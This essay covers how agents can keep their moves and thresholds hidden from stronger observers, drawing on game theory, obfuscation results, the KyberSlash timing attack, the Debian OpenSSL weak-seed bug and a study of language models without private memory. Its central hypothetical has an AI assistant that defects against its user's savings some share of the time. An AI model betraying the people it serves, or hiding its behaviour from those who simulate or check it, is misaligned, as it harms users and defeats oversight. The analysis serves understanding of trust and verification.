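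Suppose that in each incident between the laptop agent and a much stronger party, the agent loses between 0 and 100 points and the other party gains them. The agent can retaliate to recover the whole loss, but doing so uses up 37 of its own points. It therefore retaliates only when a loss exceeds 37 points. It stores this threshold in a file encrypted with a 256-bit key.

The stronger party can estimate the threshold without the file. The threshold must lie between the largest loss the agent let pass and the smallest one it punished, and the stronger party can look up both in the record. If the record covers 100 incidents of random size, the gap between those two losses averages about 2 points.

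The stronger party could also find the agent's retaliation threshold by experiment. It causes a loss of 50 points, and the agent retaliates. It then tries 25, which the agent lets pass, and 37.5, which the agent punishes. If it keeps halving the range, after seven tests it knows that the threshold is between 36.7 and 37.5, and it has provoked only two retaliations. From then on it can repeatedly take 36.7 points without provoking retaliation.

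The theorems about pseudorandom functions don't help the agent here, because its rule doesn't use a key. Bargaining reveals similar information. In the earlier model, a party that refuses an offer of 0.35 shows that its cost of fighting is below 0.15.

Real agents rarely follow a rule with a single fixed number. Their reactions may depend on many things, such as who caused the loss and what happened last time. An observer then has to work out which circumstances matter, and a more capable observer would probably have a bigger advantage here than in the simple example.

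### When the odds are enough

An agent can hide its next move by using a keyed function, but the other player can still learn from the record how often it makes each move. This does no harm in matching pennies, where the agent plays each move half the time. In games that aren't zero-sum, knowing these frequencies may be enough for the other player to choose a good response.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a game in which Alice can entrust $100,000 of savings to an AI assistant from the company Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000.

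Suppose the AI decides at random and cooperates with 90% of customers. Alice then expects to gain $12,500. At 70% she would expect to lose $12,500, and at 80% she would expect to break even. She only needs to know whether the AI's rate of cooperation is above 80%, so she doesn't have to predict what it will do with her own savings. If she can see how it treated 100 earlier customers, she can estimate a rate of 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

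### Copying the agent

Whoever copies the agent's program and memory also gets its seed and can use it to compute every move the agent will make. The agent would have to generate new random bits to become opaque again.

The agent's builder might try to scramble the program so that it still runs but nobody can read the seed. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. Ideally, anyone holding the scrambled program could efficiently learn only what they could have learned by running it on inputs of their choice. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program.

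The proof uses two programs, C and D, that contain the same two random strings, a and b. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. With 128-bit strings, each input to C has one chance in 2^128 of being a. A program written without knowing the strings is about as unlikely to turn a into b, so D will output 0 for it. This person therefore can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros.

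But someone who holds the text of both programs can run D on C, and D will output 1. Given the program that always outputs zeros, D would almost certainly output 0. Scrambling the text doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled C still turns a into b.

The same trick works on a single program that contains both C and D and a switch between them. If the program accepts only short inputs, the scrambled C may be too long to give to D. Barak and colleagues dealt with this by having D supply *a* in encrypted form and carry out logical operations on encrypted bits. The holder can then work through C one operation at a time.

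If one-way functions exist, then some pseudorandom functions have a key that anyone can efficiently recover from any program that computes the function. Barak and colleagues acknowledged that their examples were contrived, so it may still be possible to obfuscate some useful programs.

They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to achieve this from four hardness assumptions. In a later survey, they reduce the number to three and note that many of the new assumptions behind earlier attempts turned out to be false.

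Indistinguishability obfuscation hides anything in a program that never affects its output. If the agent's program contains a private note that it never uses, the scrambled version looks the same as one with a blank note. But the threshold of 37 affects what the agent does, so someone with a copy of the program can run the seven tests on it and find the threshold without provoking any real retaliation. They can also run the copy to see the agent's next move in matching pennies. Even ideal obfuscation wouldn't prevent this, because the scrambled program still has to behave like the original.

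### Simulating an agent before dealing with it

Alice could use a copy of Bobble's AI in the same way. If she deals with Bobble only once and can't check the AI, Bobble does best to make it defect, so she keeps her savings at home. Kovařík and colleagues then let her pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. They assume that the AI can't tell the simulation from the actual interaction, or at least can't react to the difference.

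This doesn't make Bobble perfectly honest. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly.

Blind trust then exposes Alice to an average loss of $7,000, which is what simulation costs. Defecting earns Bobble, the AI, $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas neither gained anything before. If simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate it five times out of six.

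Bobble therefore has a reason to share the AI's code, much as a negotiator may choose to disclose a favourable fact. In zero-sum games, however, simulation helps only the simulator, and in some other games it helps only the player who can be simulated. The table shows a game of this last kind, with the simulator's payoff first.

| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
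| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the only equilibrium is for the simulator to play down and the other player to play left, which gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. If the simulator always reads the other player's move before replying, the other player plays right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives it 1 and the other player 2, so it would do better if it couldn't read the other player at all.

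Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, studied agents with a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict. The simulator then learns only the probability of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, it learns that the agent plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help it win.

In games like Alice's, such randomness can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust the AI as long as it cooperates at least 80% of the time. Bobble therefore has no reason to set the rate any higher. At 80%, she would only break even on the deal and wouldn't recover the $7,000 cost of the simulation, so she doesn't pay for it. Bobble would exploit blind trust, so she keeps her savings at home.

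Simulation helps again if Alice has a safer option, such as partial trust. In an example from the follow-up paper, full trust earns her $20,000 if the AI cooperates and loses her $100,000 if it defects, while partial trust earns her $10,000 or loses her $25,000. She prefers full trust only if the AI cooperates at least 88% of the time. The AI's owner earns more when she trusts it fully, so he mostly keeps its cooperation rate at that level, and both sides profit if simulation is cheap enough.

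### Timing leaks and weak seeds

An observer who can't copy the agent may still be able to time its answers. Kyber, the encryption scheme that became ML-KEM, often divides by 3,329, and its official reference code divided numbers that depend on the secret key. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) found that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, turn these divisions into division instructions under common settings, such as one that makes programs smaller. These instructions take longer for some numbers than for others, so the code's running time depended on the key. Programmers could reasonably have expected the compiler to replace each division with a multiplication that always takes the same time.

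To exploit this, an attacker sends specially made ciphertexts whose decryption depends on a small part of the key. The time each decryption takes reveals a little about that part, and the attacker gradually pieces the key together. On one small processor that measured its own running time, the attack recovered the key within four minutes in all ten trials, using 24,576 decryptions. It also worked when a separate device did the timing.

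That attack exploited a leak in the re-encryption check, the safeguard that KINDI's designers left out. Several maintainers quickly patched their software after Bernstein and colleagues told them about the problem. The researchers also adapted Valgrind, a tool for finding faults in running programs, to look for similar leaks. They used it to check more than 1,000 cryptographic programs and found several other potential weaknesses.

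An agent can also start with a bad seed. In September 2006 Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, changed its copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL to stop warnings from Valgrind, a debugging tool. The change also stopped OpenSSL's random number generator from mixing in unpredictable data, according to *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009), and nobody noticed until May 2008. On a given type of machine, almost the only input that still varied was the process ID, a number the system assigns to each running program. It had 32,768 possible values, or 15 bits.

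Across different machines and software versions, there were 294,912 possible keys of each length. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days, then look up any server's public key in the list to find its private key.

Suppose the agent used this generator to choose an AES-256 key for matching pennies, and the predictor knew what kind of machine the agent had. After 15 moves, the record would fit the true seed and, on average, one wrong seed. After 25 moves, the chance that any wrong seed still fit would be about 0.1%. A laptop could predict each move as easily as a supercomputer, by taking a majority vote among the seeds that still fit. It would guess wrong at most 15 times, so it would win at least 970 points over 1,000 rounds.

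Some busy web servers were harder to predict because every connection changed the generator's state. An attacker who hadn't seen all the connections since the server started would soon lose track of that state.

Patching the software didn't repair keys it had already produced. Yilek and colleagues monitored more than 50,000 servers from shortly after the announcement and found weak keys on 751 of them. Almost six months later, about 30% of the servers that had weak keys at the start still had them.

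### Language models without private memory

Opacity also requires an agent to have somewhere to keep a secret, which an ordinary chatbot may lack. Chat systems commonly discard a model's private reasoning after each reply, so the model writes the next one from the public conversation alone. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that such a model can't reliably host a game of hangman.

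Suppose the host has shown the letters C and A followed by a blank, and the player guesses T. The answer is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so a model that relies only on the conversation is equally likely to say yes in both. It therefore can't always give the right answer for the word it chose at the start.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models. After four turns of a game, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first copy and rejected the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as a medical student might ask it to. The table gives the range of pass rates across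 the models.

| What the model could use | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 30–100% | 16–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly failed because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret never appears there. Private notes worked much better and usually took fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much space. But even with notes, one model never passed more than 20% of the illness tests, often because it revealed the illness during the conversation.

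Private notes are only as safe as the computer that stores them. A model could instead send the round number to an external tool that holds the key and receive heads or tails. The key would then never enter the conversation or the model's notes, although whoever ran the tool could read the key.

A model without private memory can still make unpredictable moves if its operator uses fresh random numbers to choose the model's words. But anyone with a copy of the model and the conversation can calculate the odds of each move.

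### Randomising chosen decisions

An agent that can keep a key secret can also use it outside matching pennies. The agent in the first example could replace its fixed threshold of 37 with a new threshold between 27 and 47 for each incident, computed by applying a keyed function to the incident's number. The stronger party could learn the range from past behaviour, but not the next threshold.

If the stronger party takes x points, where x is between 27 and 47, the agent lets it keep them with probability (47 − x)/20. The stronger party gets nothing if the agent retaliates, so its expected gain is x(47 − x)/20, which is highest at x = 27. Against the fixed threshold it could take almost 37, so the random thresholds save the agent about 10 points each time.

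This leaves the agent worse off when losses happen by accident. If an accidental loss is 32 points, the agent retaliates a quarter of the time, giving up 37 points to recover 32. If the loss is 42 points, it fails to retaliate a quarter of the time, although retaliating would have saved it 5 points. In both cases, it ends up 1.25 points worse off on average. For accidental losses spread evenly between 27 and 47 points, the average is about 0.83 points.

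A fixed threshold of 27 would deter the stronger party just as well, but the agent would lose 2.5 points per accident. If all accidental losses fall in this range, the random thresholds are better than the original rule as long as the stronger party deliberately causes more than about one incident in 13. The agent has to follow the thresholds it draws, even when it loses more by retaliating than it recovers.

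Randomising is a worse idea when one action is clearly best. If the quickest route takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 30, tossing a coin to choose between them adds five minutes to the average trip. Each percentage point of random defection by Bobble's AI lowers Alice's expected gain by $1,250. If the AI defects more than 20% of the time, she would rather keep her savings at home.
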